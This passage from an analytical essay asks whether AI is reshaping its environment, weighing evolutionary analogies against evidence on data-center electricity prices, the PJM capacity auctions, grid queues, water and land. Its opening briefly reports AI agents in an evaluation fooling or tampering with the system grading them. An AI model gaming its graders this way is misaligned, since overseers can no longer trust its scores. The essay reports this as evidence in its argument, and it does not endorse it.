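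*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a stronger example, a capability evaluation at OpenAI in which much of the activity of roughly 1,200 AI agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. A grader is almost literally part of an AI system's selective environment. If its scores decided which model the company trained further, successful tampering would come close to meeting the biological definition. But developers who notice the tampering can discard the score and may penalize the model.

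AI models seem to have what evolution requires. Lo and Zhao point out that models vary through training, that deployment and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) copy them, and that they compete for computing power, capital and attention. None of this requires models to intend to reproduce. Inheritance could also be more flexible than in animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describing work by three evolutionary and AI researchers, notes that evolvable AI could pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

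Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, separates what AI controls in this process from what people control. The model takes the form

yₜ₊₁ = QF yₜ

- y lists how many copies of each program exist in generation t.
- F holds each program's fitness, the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants.
- Q holds the probability that each program, when it designs a successor, produces any particular new program.

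Suppose programs A and B are equally common. A always designs C, B always designs D, and people give A's descendants three times as much computing power as B's. C then makes up 75 percent of the next generation. People set the three-to-one ratio but did not choose what C and D would be like.

This model has selection but no niche construction, because a program's fitness does not depend on what earlier programs did to their surroundings. Lo and Zhao's model does include this dependence, with people as the part of the environment that AI changes. AI behavior affects the growth of the human population, which in turn affects how much help AI systems get when they fail.

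### Breeding and building

Scholars disagree about how much people still control AI's evolution. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments without people directing it. They think AI capable of Darwinian evolution may emerge soon. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that current AI is still a product of breeding. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly uses a language model to rewrite coding agents, keeps the versions that do well on tests people chose.

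Müller and colleagues object that nobody is in overall charge once anyone can download and copy a model. Boudry answers that medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders. For large data centers, Boudry's argument is currently stronger, because a model that needs thousands of processors runs only if somebody pays for them. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against irreversible harm. This principle supports safeguards but does not establish how close AI is to escaping human selection.

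An organism that is bred can still construct a niche, though. Sheep change the pasture they graze even when a farmer decides which rams will breed. Whether the third reading holds therefore depends on how much of the construction AI systems do, as well as on the outcome of the breeding dispute.

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and Harris describes their role in designing the next generation of AI systems as substantial and increasing. They therefore help build the code and training runs that produce their successors, while people still choose the tests and decide what to fund.

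### Who decides where to build

For physical sites, by contrast, companies choose the land and sign the contracts, utilities decide whether they can supply the power, and public authorities can refuse permission. The Netherlands and Ireland have both imposed moratoriums, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026), which also treats water systems as a constraint on where companies can build and how fast they can expand. Pursuit's *The cloud is made of concrete* says that "AI has become the client" of the construction industry, though its next sentence more accurately names the AI industry as the client. Pursuit also notes that AI is already a design tool that can optimize floor plans and catch clashes in three-dimensional designs. But none of these works describes an AI system that chose a site and committed money to it on its own authority. Harris also assumes that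 people, for now, control computing resources.

Someone could reply that niche construction doesn't require authority, since earthworms change the soil without deciding to. Organisms can also change their surroundings by attracting other organisms. Yeast, for example, alters fruit in ways that attract flies, which then spread the yeast. Useful AI models attract investment in much the same way, and that investment pays for data centers.

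This is probably the best argument for extending the third reading to land and power, but the comparison with yeast is imperfect. Yeast that attracts more flies gets carried further, whereas when a successful model prompts a utility to expand the grid, rival models may benefit just as much. Lo and Zhao make the same point about the benefits AI provides to people. If all AI lineages share in those benefits, selection does not favor the lineage that provided them. Here too, the link is the company that owns the model, whose successors gain an advantage mainly when the company spends the revenue on computing power and reserves that power for them.

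The second reading currently fits the built environment best. The third could become a better fit if companies let AI agents choose sites and negotiate for electricity without anyone seriously reviewing the results. Human signatures on the contracts would be poor evidence against the third reading if the signers had no practical way to check what they signed.

### How a data center differs from an aluminum smelter

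If companies do the building, AI's effect on the landscape may be nothing new. Aluminum smelters use a lot of electricity day and night, so companies have long built them where power is cheap and reshaped the surroundings to get it. In the early 1950s, Alcan dammed the Nechako River in British Columbia and sent the water through a tunnel to a new power station for a smelter at Kitimat. The project displaced the Cheslatta people, and the smelter still runs on the river's power. Kitimat would satisfy premises 1 and 2 as well as any data center does, yet people don't generally think aluminum was disempowering humanity.

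One proposed difference between AI and other industries is that AI acts on the infrastructure it uses. *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (2026) describes AI as both a consumer and an optimizer of infrastructure, and treats the resulting loop as a source of acceleration. Smelters also use the grid and contribute to it, by producing the metal in most overhead power lines, but AI can help design and operate the grid. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* gives an example from water systems, where utilities lose about 30 percent of treated water to leaks and other causes. AI tools that reduced those losses could free water for cooling methods that need less electricity, leaving more power for computing. Households could also benefit from the saved water, so such a loop would not necessarily leave people worse off.

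Data centers are also more versatile than smelters, which make aluminum and earn less when its price falls. A data center can switch to whatever computation pays best, as Korecki and Carissimo observe, so the collapse of one market is less likely to close it. The surroundings built for it may therefore last longer, although this is a difference of degree.

The most important difference is that AI, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, increasingly replaces human labor and cognition, and so weakens implicit alignment. Alcan needed a workforce at Kitimat and built a town to house it. Aluminum did not replace the engineers who planned the dam or the officials who approved it, and the government that granted the water rights still depended on taxpayers and workers. A town that objects to a data center has less labor to withhold than one that objected to a smelter, and AI may eventually do the work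 of the planners who hear the objection.

This difference comes from what the data center produces and has little to do with the concrete and power lines around it. It is also still partly a prediction. AI has taken over much of writing software, but people and the companies they run still make the decisions about rivers, grids and land. Until that changes, evidence that data centers strain a grid or a river shows a kind of harm that a smelter can also do, and it supports the claim about disempowerment only when combined with evidence that institutions are coming to need people less.

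## Electricity: when data centers compete with other users

A data center strains a grid much as an aluminum smelter does, so evidence about electricity bears mainly on premise 2, that what suits the machines sometimes leaves people worse supplied. Several groups of economists have estimated how data centers affect household bills. They disagree about whether bills rise or fall, but most of the effects they find are small. The effects look larger in a few places where the grid has run short of capacity.

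### How much electricity data centers use

Data centers use roughly 4.5 percent of US electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, expects that share to reach 11.8 percent by 2030, within a range of 9.5 to 15 percent, according to *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026). Researchers also expect data centers to account for more than 40 percent of the growth in US demand over the next five years. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) gives a share of 5 percent for 2024 and a range of 9 to 17 percent for 2030.

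The IEA estimates that data centers worldwide used 415 million megawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of all electricity, and expects their use to more than double by 2030. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that such totals also include cloud storage, streaming and financial services. They are therefore an upper limit on AI's electricity use. AI probably accounts for a larger share of the growth than of the total, since the new buildings designed for it use unusually dense equipment.

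Data centers' electricity demand is more concentrated than national and global averages suggest. They use over 20 percent of the electricity in Virginia and 22 percent in Ireland. Single sites have also become very large. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest operating AI data center, with an estimated 946 MW of power for its computers alone. At 70 percent of that level, those computers would use as much electricity in a year as about 550,000 average US households.

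### Energy, peak capacity and room on the local network

A data center can compete with other users for electricity at three points, and it may cause a shortage at one without affecting the other two.

Energy is the electricity that power plants generate hour by hour. Grid operators run the cheapest available plants first and add more expensive ones as demand rises. In most US wholesale markets, the cost of the last plant needed sets the price for everyone. A new data center can therefore raise the price a household's supplier pays, but it rarely takes energy away from the household, because some plant can usually burn more gas (and often use more cooling water).

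Peak capacity is the amount of generation operators can count on in the few hours of the year when demand is highest. If a region has 100 gigawatts of dependable plants, it can't serve 101 gigawatts on a hot afternoon, whatever anyone offers to pay, and new plants take years to build. A data center that runs through the peak needs capacity for its full load, but it would need almost none if it switched off for those few hours, which would barely reduce its energy use over the year.

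Nearby power lines and substations can carry only so much electricity, and spare power elsewhere in the country doesn't help a town whose substation is full. Utilities commonly allocate this local capacity in order of application rather than to the highest bidder, so competition for it leads to longer waits and may not affect prices at all.

### How a new customer changes everyone else's bill

A large new customer can lower other people's bills because much of what they pay covers fixed costs. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power lines, plants and other fixed costs, and sells 10 million MWh a year. It has to recover $100 per MWh to cover those costs. A new 500 MW data center running at 80 percent of capacity adds 3.5 million MWh of annual sales. If the utility can serve it with the equipment it already has, the fixed cost falls to about $74 per MWh.

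The saving disappears if the utility has to build a lot. In this example, an extra $350 million a year in fixed costs would bring the figure back to $100 per MWh, and anything more would raise it further. The utility also risks building for a data center that never opens. It would then have to recover $1.35 billion from its original 10 million MWh, or $135 per MWh. These figures are invented, but they show why two careful studies could find opposite effects in places with different amounts of spare equipment.

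Who pays for the new equipment depends on how regulators divide the costs. A utility can charge a data center directly for a substation that serves only that data center. The cost of a long transmission line that serves the whole region is harder to assign, and regulators usually spread it over many customers. Martin and Peskoe argue in *How you subsidize Big Tech with your electricity bill* that utilities compete for technology companies by offering them discounted rates, and use their monopolies to shift the cost of the discounts onto the public.

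Bills can also go up when nobody receives a discount, because everyone's fair share grows when the system becomes more expensive to run. A 2024 study for Virginia's legislature, which Marciniak summarizes, found that data centers were paying their full cost of service under existing rates. It still estimated that investment to meet future demand, higher energy prices and more imported power could together add about $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's generation and transmission costs.

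Capacity markets can have a much larger effect on other customers, because one auction sets the price for all of them. Suppose a region needs 100,000 MW of capacity and the auction price is $50 per megawatt per day, so its customers pay $5 million a day. New data centers then add 5,000 MW to the forecast, the auction has to accept more expensive offers, and the price rises to $150. The data centers pay $750,000 a day for their own capacity, but everyone else pays $15 million instead of $5 million for the same amount. The extra money goes to the owners of power plants, most of which were already running. In theory, the high price then attracts new plants, which bring it down.

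### The PJM auctions

The grid operator PJM serves about 66 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia, including the data center cluster in Northern Virginia. It normally buys capacity three years ahead, based on a forecast of demand. The reserve margin is the capacity beyond the forecast peak. The prices and reserve margins below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The data center figures come from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the company that independently monitors PJM's markets.

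| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Data centers in the forecast (MW) | Reserve margin sought | Reserve margin obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 7,927 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 11,993 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 17,071 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 21,470 | 20.0% | 14.7% |

Capacity for a household that draws 2 kilowatts during the peak would cost about $21 a year at the first of these prices and about $237 at the last. Not every household pays the difference, because many suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts.

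Monitoring Analytics estimates that including data centers in the demand forecast added $6.3 billion to the cost of the 2028/29 auction, or 38 percent of the $16.4 billion total. Data centers make up only about 13 percent of the peak demand PJM was planning for, but the additional demand raises the price of all the other capacity too. Over the last four auctions, the added cost is $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of all capacity charges.

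Data centers accounted for $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction, and about $6.2 billion of that was for data centers that had not yet been built, according to the trade news site Utility Dive. If developers cancel these projects, customers will have paid higher prices because of a wrong forecast. Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency, noted in July 2026 that some major projects were being canceled as opposition grew.

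Besides the growth in data centers, the ninefold price rise between 2024/25 and 2025/26 coincided with a new PJM formula for how much each plant counts toward meeting peak demand. The installed capacity offered at auction rose from 154,000 MW to about 171,000 MW, partly because a large Virginia utility had rejoined. Yet the capacity that PJM bought, measured by what it credited to each plant, fell from about 147,000 to 136,000 MW. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, rebuilt PJM's planning model and concluded that errors in the original cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy forecasts, and its readers include people who invest in data centers.

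This explanation and the monitor's can both be right. Monitoring Analytics estimated what the auctions would have cost under the same rules without data centers, while Boswall and colleagues estimated the cost with the same data centers but a better model. When a price spike requires two causes, removing either one prevents much of it, so the two estimates include some of the same costs. The monitor's figure is good evidence that households would have paid less without data centers, but it doesn't show that data centers had to cost them this much.

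The table also shows the effect of competition shifting from price to reliability. Since the 2026/27 auction, PJM has capped the price, partly to protect customers. The last two auctions both reached the cap, so further demand could not raise the price and the region fell short of its target instead, by 6,831 MW in July 2026. PJM says the shortfall does not necessarily mean that it will fail to serve customers, but that it would operate with smaller reserves and more risk. Everyone on the grid shares that risk, whether or not they use AI.

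High prices have so far brought in little new supply. In the July 2026 auction, PJM bought only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades, while its requirement rose by about 3,600 MW. PJM attributes the earlier shortfall to data center growth and "global supply chain friction", and adds that a price cap can discourage investment. Staff at New Jersey's utility regulator write that obstacles outside the market also prevent new supply from arriving as fast as needed (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues 2026, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*). PJM expects its summer peak demand to grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW by 2030.

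Capacity is only one part of the cost of power. In the first half of 2026, the total wholesale cost in PJM was $114.50 per megawatt-hour, up 50 percent in a year, although demand grew by 2.5 percent. Monitoring Analytics attributes $11.11 of that total, or 9.7 percent, to the effect of data centers on capacity prices. An average US household would pay nearly $10 more a month if its supplier passed on the full $11.11.

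Most of the increase came from energy, which rose from $49 to $73 per megawatt-hour. The monitor's estimate leaves out any effect data centers had on energy prices (Utility Dive, 2026), so their full effect is probably higher than $11. But energy cost $155 per megawatt-hour in January and $48 in June. Data centers were running in both months, so they cannot explain most of that difference.

### What happened to retail prices

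Outside PJM, electricity has not generally become more expensive where demand grew fastest. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, led by Ryan Wiser, found that US retail prices tended to rise less where electricity sales grew more. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, reports that PJM was the exception in that study. In California, average prices rose by 40 percent between 2019 and 2024, mainly because of wildfire costs, while data centers grew only modestly.

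A correlation like this could mislead because developers look for cheap power. If they build where prices are low and stable, data centers will appear harmless even when they push prices up. Watten and colleagues, at the utility-funded research institute EPRI, tried to remove this bias. They needed a factor that had attracted data centers to some states but was otherwise unrelated to today's electricity prices. They chose the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan had assigned to each state, because companies later laid fiber-optic cable along the highways and data centers went where the cable was.

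Using this method on data from 2015 to 2024, they found that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5 percent. The average customer lived in a state where capacity grew by about 160 percent between 2019 and 2024, and they conclude that this growth cut prices by roughly 6 percent. (If each further doubling had the same effect, the cut would be closer to 5 percent.) They attribute the lower prices to fixed costs being spread over more electricity sales and to new plants that were cheaper than the old ones. They found no sign that costs had shifted to households.

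The method works only if the old highway plan affects electricity prices through data centers alone. This assumption is open to doubt because states with many miles of highway are usually large and populous, and may have more room for cheap wind and solar power. Watten and colleagues control for population and economic activity, and the result holds when they account for new generation of each type and when they exclude California. These checks make the study the most careful evidence that data centers have lowered bills, but it covers an earlier and smaller wave of construction.

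Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, found a small increase instead. They matched 385 data centers to the 42 utilities that served them between 2020 and 2025, and estimated what prices would have been without the additional capacity. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the data centers raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour and industrial prices by $5.40. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $1.70 more a month. The residential increase was about 4 percent of the total rise in residential prices over the period.

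Two more working papers report increases. One from MIT estimates that data centers raised US residential rates by 2.1 percent, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At the average price in July 2026, that is a little under $4 per megawatt-hour, about twice what Rana and colleagues found. The other, a Georgia Tech study of a subset of US counties, finds a small average increase after a county's first data center arrives, according to E3.

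Timing probably explains much of the disagreement. The EPRI data end in 2024, when capacity in PJM still cost about $29 per megawatt per day, and the higher prices did not reach customers until June 2025. Watten and colleagues warn that their result may not extend to larger AI sites. They say it depends on the grid adding capacity affordably, which turbine backlogs, transformer shortages and slow permits could prevent. All three problems are plausible in PJM, where new supply has fallen far behind demand.

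The size of the area studied also matters. A study of whole states averages utilities that had to build a great deal with others that had equipment to spare, whereas Rana and colleagues looked only at utilities that serve data centers. The monitor's figures instead measure payments in a wholesale market, some of which suppliers have hedged, and include demand that has not arrived.

So the studies are consistent with data centers lowering bills slightly while a grid has spare equipment and raising them once it has run out. However, Rana and colleagues found smaller effects on households where utilities had already been using their infrastructure more heavily, and one would expect those systems to have less room for new demand. Perhaps those utilities were better at managing large customers, since the effects were also smaller where utilities had experience with heavy industry. The researchers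 found no discernible increase from data centers owned by the large technology companies, and attributed the increases to colocation centers, which rent space to other businesses.

Averages also hide how unevenly the costs fall. In November 2026, CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* covered a study which found that lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share. Even so, effects of this size are far from absolute disempowerment. Losing a few dollars a month matters to a poor family, but a rise in fuel prices or a bad wildfire season can easily cost it more.

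### Where other users had to wait

In west London, the shortage was on the local electricity network. Data centers clustered along the M4 motorway, mainly in the boroughs of Ealing, Hillingdon and Hounslow, and reserved much of the spare capacity there. Starting in 2022, some housing developers learned they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection, according to a London Assembly report that Marciniak cites. Local businesses also had to delay their growth.

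This is one of the clearest examples of rivalry, because people who needed homes waited while data centers that had applied earlier held the capacity. Population growth and the rising number of buildings and vehicles using electricity also contributed to the shortage. The network made the problem worse by allocating capacity first-come, first-served, so nobody had to decide whether a data center or a housing estate mattered more. A data center can also request far more at once than a builder does, so a few early applications can use up years of spare capacity.

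Ireland had the same problem on a national scale. Data centers used 5 percent of the country's electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024. The grid around Dublin became so congested that the operator stopped accepting new data centers there for several years. Under the Irish regulator's newer rules, network companies must consider whether a proposed site is in a constrained area. The data center must provide enough generation or storage to meet its maximum demand and develop additional renewable supply.

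Ireland's response shows that a government can refuse to connect a powerful industry to the grid and later set terms for new connections. But Ireland acted after network companies had signed contracts that could take the share to 31 percent by 2034. People can still change the conditions for new projects, but to limit the growth already agreed, they would have to break or buy out those contracts. This is a mild form of lock-in, and it gives some support to the claim in premise 3 that institutions adapt to machine needs faster than people can correct them.

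PJM's shortfall is more recent, and the loss is less visible. With a reserve margin of 14.7 percent instead of 20, people lose some protection against blackouts during extreme heat or cold, but nobody has to wait for a home as a result. In Ireland and London, the main harm was to users who wanted to connect or expand. There is little evidence that existing households have lost their supply to a data center.

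### Making data centers pay, generate or switch off

Regulators have begun to write separate tariffs for very large customers. In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator required new data centers above 25 megawatts in AEP Ohio's territory to pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This protects other customers if a data center shrinks or never opens. Soon afterward, AEP Ohio reported that its list of proposed data centers had fallen from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of those projects were probably speculative, and others may have moved to states with easier terms, so the drop doesn't show how much real demand the tariff prevented.

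*AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight*, by the environmental advocacy group NRDC, accepts that data centers are raising wholesale prices but argues that regulators could set their tariffs high enough to lower everyone else's rates. This is possible in principle because a company that urgently needs power may be willing to pay well above the cost of supplying it. But a state that wants to attract the company, and may be offering it tax breaks, has a reason not to set the tariff that high.

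A tariff of this kind cannot fully solve the problem in PJM. It controls what a data center pays, but even a data center that pays its whole bill raises prices for other customers through its effect on the capacity auction. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price increases. Joseph Bowring, who heads the market monitor, says in Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) that they cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules.

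Bowring proposes taking data centers out of the main auction. They would first have to arrange their own generation, and those that could not would buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Other customers would then pay a price set by their own demand. PJM moved partway toward this in August 2026, when it asked federal regulators to approve an extra auction to fill the shortfall. It warned that the plan depends on states protecting retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM expects data center demand to grow by as much as 70 gigawatts by 2038.

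The extra auction would add supply but leave data centers in the forecast for the ordinary auction. In November the monitor and consumer advocates from several states asked PJM to postpone the next ordinary auction, due in December, until it had removed data centers from the forecast. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports their warning that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. The dispute is useful evidence about premise 3 because the monitor has published the cost and proposed a remedy, and governors from the region have formed a group to press their interests. Meanwhile, PJM has held four auctions with data centers in the forecast.

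On-site generation avoids some of these conflicts. A data center with its own gas plant needs less room on the grid, and it doesn't bid up the price of capacity if it never relies on the grid. But it still competes for gas and for turbines, which manufacturers can't supply fast enough, so a utility that wants to replace an old plant may wait longer or pay more. Neighbors may also breathe exhaust from the data center's plant. On-site generation reduces competition overall only if the data center adds supply that nobody else would have built.

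Flexible demand could make more difference, since capacity is short for only a few hours a year. In 2025, researchers at Duke University estimated that US grids could take 76 gigawatts of new demand without additional power plants if the new users cut their consumption by 0.25 percent over the year, equal to about 22 hours of complete shutdown. The estimate doesn't account for congestion on local networks, so flexible demand would not necessarily have helped the house builders in west London.

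Operators of AI data centers can pause the training of a model more easily than they can stop answering users, and they can shift some work to other regions. But idle chips lose value while earning nothing, so operators have a financial reason not to cut back. Many would prefer to run their diesel generators, which protects the grid but pollutes the air nearby. The offer of a faster grid connection may persuade them to cut back anyway. A developer facing a wait of several years could reasonably accept 22 lost hours a year to open early.

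In a severe power shortage, utilities usually black out neighborhoods in turn. Texas changed this in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which requires new users of 75 MW or more to install equipment that lets operators disconnect them when the grid is close to failing. The grid operator PJM has been developing a similar arrangement, under which large new users without their own generation would face cuts before other customers. Under rules like these, a data center could still raise a family's electricity bill, but it would lose power before the family did in a severe shortage, as long as legislators and regulators kept the rules in place.

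## Cooling, water and land

Removing heat from a data center takes water, more electricity, or both. The data center and the power plants that supply it also occupy land. As with electricity, most of the evidence bears on premise 2, the claim that people sometimes end up worse supplied. Local conditions matter even more for water than for electricity, because a town can't import water from the next state as easily as a grid imports power.

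### How cooling trades water for electricity

After liquid or air carries heat away from the chips, cooling methods differ mainly in how they move that heat from the building to the outside air.

Evaporating one liter of water in a cooling tower absorbs about 0.68 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat, so a site that removed all its heat this way would lose about 1.5 liters for every kWh of electricity it used. Air cooling avoids this loss, but its refrigeration compressors use a lot of electricity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026), evaporative systems are generally more energy efficient than waterless ones, and cooling towers are the main reason some sites consume so much water.

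Developers often promise "closed-loop" cooling, in which the same fluid circulates through sealed pipes and very little escapes. But the heat in that fluid still has to leave the building. Operators can remove it with dry coils or an evaporative tower, so a site's water consumption also depends on which one they use.

Weather affects all of these methods. On cool days, equipment called an economizer can use outside air or water directly, so the compressors can shut down. Running the computer rooms slightly warmer has a similar effect. On hot days, evaporative sites need the most water and air-cooled sites need the most electricity, often when household demand for both is high. A site that saves water in a desert may therefore add to the peak demand that grids such as PJM already struggle to meet.

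### What counts as water use

Water withdrawn is everything a site takes from a river, well or pipe, and water consumed is the part it doesn't return, usually because it evaporates. The developers of the Stratos Project, the very large site planned in Utah, expect to divert 1,215 acre-feet a year and return 229, consuming about 987. (An acre-foot is about 1.23 million liters.) Consumption matters more to people downstream, while withdrawal matters to a town whose pumps and pipes have to deliver the water.

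Confusing water withdrawal with water consumption can mislead. An explainer from the London School of Economics gives a projection that AI worldwide will account for 4.2 to 6.6 trillion liters of water withdrawal in 2027. US data centers consumed 66 billion liters on site in 2023, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *AI's Cooling Problem* (2025). The first figure is at least 60 times the second, but they measure different things in different places and years.

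Power plants also consume water, mostly for their own cooling. The IEA estimates that about 60 percent of the water a US data center consumes is lost at power plants and 40 percent on site. Switching to air cooling reduces consumption on site but increases it at the power plant, because air cooling uses more electricity. Suppose the switch saves 1.8 liters on site for each kilowatt-hour of computing but requires another 0.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity, from a plant that consumes one liter per kilowatt-hour. The plant then consumes an extra 0.2 liters. In this example, total consumption falls by 1.6 liters, but people near the power plant, who may live in a different river basin, end up with slightly less water.

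The largest published totals for AI's water use include the water used to generate its electricity. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, projects that by 2030 the water footprint of the energy that powers AI will equal the basic domestic water needs of all 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *UN Scientists*, a summary from the UN's regional information center (UNRIC).

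If basic needs are 20 to 50 liters per person per day, that comes to between 9 and 24 trillion liters a year. Forecasters expect data centers to use 945 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, so the total works out to 10 to 25 liters per kilowatt-hour, many times what a cooling tower evaporates. Totals this high probably depend on how researchers treat sources such as hydropower, whose reservoirs lose water to evaporation whether or not a data center buys the electricity. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how much drinking water AI will take from people in Africa or elsewhere.

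### A worked example

Operators compare sites by water usage effectiveness, the liters a site consumes for each kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses. A rate of 1.8 is about what one would expect from a site that removes all its heat by evaporation, once the heat from pumps, fans and other overhead is included. For a computing load of 100 MW running all year:

- 100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours = 876 million kWh
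- 876 million kWh × 1.8 liters = 1.58 billion liters a year
- 1.58 billion liters ÷ 365 = 4.3 million liters a day

Measured rates for individual sites are hard to find because utilities usually combine a data center's consumption with that of their other customers, and their contracts with operators may restrict what they disclose. The table therefore replaces 1.8 with a national average and with the rate implied by the Stratos plan, which nobody has yet tested in operation.

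| Basis for the rate | Liters per kWh | Liters a year | Liters a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heat removed by evaporation | 1.8 | 1.58 billion | 4.3 million |
| US average, 2023 | 0.375 | 330 million | 900,000 |
| Stratos plan | 0.0185 | 16 million | 44,000 |

The national rate is the 66 billion liters divided by the 176 million megawatt-hours that US data centers used in 2023. That electricity includes cooling. The Congressional Research Service estimates that computing uses roughly half or more of the total, so the rate per kilowatt-hour of computing could be up to twice as high. The Stratos rate is based on its 7.5 gigawatts of generators running at full power all year. If they averaged 70 percent, the rate would be about 0.026.

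The first and last rows still differ by a factor of nearly 100, so anyone who multiplies a site's megawatts by a standard rate could easily be wrong by that much. A town judging a proposal needs to know which cooling method the developer will install, ideally with that method written into the permit.

### National totals and local shortages

The case that people worry too much about water starts with national totals. US data centers directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023 (roughly the 66 billion liters above), or about half a liter a day for each American. The IEA estimates that a 100 MW data center consumes about as much water on site as 2,600 households. That is modest for a facility that uses enough electricity to supply tens of thousands of households.

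The Congressional Research Service also repeats an estimate from the American Water Works Association that data centers account for about 2 percent of US water consumption. This is hard to reconcile with 17 billion gallons. If that were 2 percent, the whole country would consume only about 7 gallons per person per day, including crop irrigation. The true share is probably far below 2 percent, which strengthens the case that the national problem is small.

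*The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that states can manage the problem without federal mandates. It recommends that states review large projects watershed by watershed, set performance standards without dictating the technology, and require each facility to disclose its water use. These are sensible recommendations, but the call for watershed reviews concedes a good deal to the critics, because it implies that national averages don't give regulators the information they need.

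The reassuring argument holds nationally, and it can hold for a single site that uses dry cooling, runs on treated wastewater, or replaces a water-intensive crop. It is weaker where many sites depend on one stressed source. A 2026 study cited by the Congressional Research Service counted 66 data centers completed or under construction in central Arizona. Phoenix, Tucson, Mesa and Scottsdale have 47 of these, and all four cities get a significant share of their water from the Colorado River. On-site water use by US data centers also tripled between 2014 and 2023, so today's small total is only limited reassurance about the next decade.

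Public water systems supply an estimated 97 percent of the water that US data centers use on site, so most sites share pipes and treatment plants with households. In many states, a public system has to serve customers in its area if it has the capacity and the water rights. Some systems charge less per gallon as a customer uses more, which can attract industry but weakens the incentive to save water. A yearly average can hide the strain of a hot week, when cooling towers and nearby lawns need water at the same time.

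Wastewater causes problems too. Each time cooling water passes through a tower, some evaporates and the minerals in the rest become more concentrated, until the operator has to discharge it. Most data centers send this water to the municipal sewage plant, sometimes with treatment chemicals and traces of metal. Flushing a new cooling system can produce a sudden large discharge, and some sewage authorities report that this can corrode their equipment. Others say they don't know enough about what data centers send them. In places with many data centers, the sewage plant may not have the capacity for all their wastewater.

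There is little good evidence that a data center has left households without water, although missing records would make such a case hard to detect. The clearest example of competition for water comes from chipmaking, an earlier stage in the supply chain. During a drought in 2021, Taiwan's government gave chipmakers priority over farmers when it rationed water, according to LSE. Voters may well have agreed with that choice, since Taiwan's economy depends heavily on chips, but it shows that officials can put industrial demand ahead of farming when there isn't enough water for both. Such worries help explain why water comes up in so many campaigns for local moratoriums.

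### Land, farms, habitat and housing

Data center buildings take up little land compared with the energy system that powers them. The UN University projects a land footprint of more than 14,500 square kilometers in 2030, about twice the Jakarta metropolitan area and about 90 times the original area of the Stratos Project, which is mostly open land. The footprint depends on the power source, since solar panels need much more land than a gas plant with the same output. A shift to cleaner energy could therefore use more land even as it reduces pollution and the need for cooling water.

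In dry regions, farmland can change use without anyone building on it, because irrigated land is worth much less to a farmer without its water. A developer can buy a ranch to get its water right. The Congressional Research Service also expects some developers to seek surface water through irrigation districts, or to convert federal project water from irrigation to industrial use. A field without irrigation may still support grazing, so only some of its farming value would be lost, but the loss would be hard to reverse once a data center depended on the water.

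Permits record some habitat losses. Anyone in the United States who fills certain wetlands or streams needs permission, usually from the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps issued 21 individual permits for data centers between 2009 and July 2026. A developer who destroys no more than half an acre of such waters can often use a general permit instead, and the Corps publishes no count of data centers that have done so, so 21 is a minimum. The permits also do not cover dry land such as forest or grassland.

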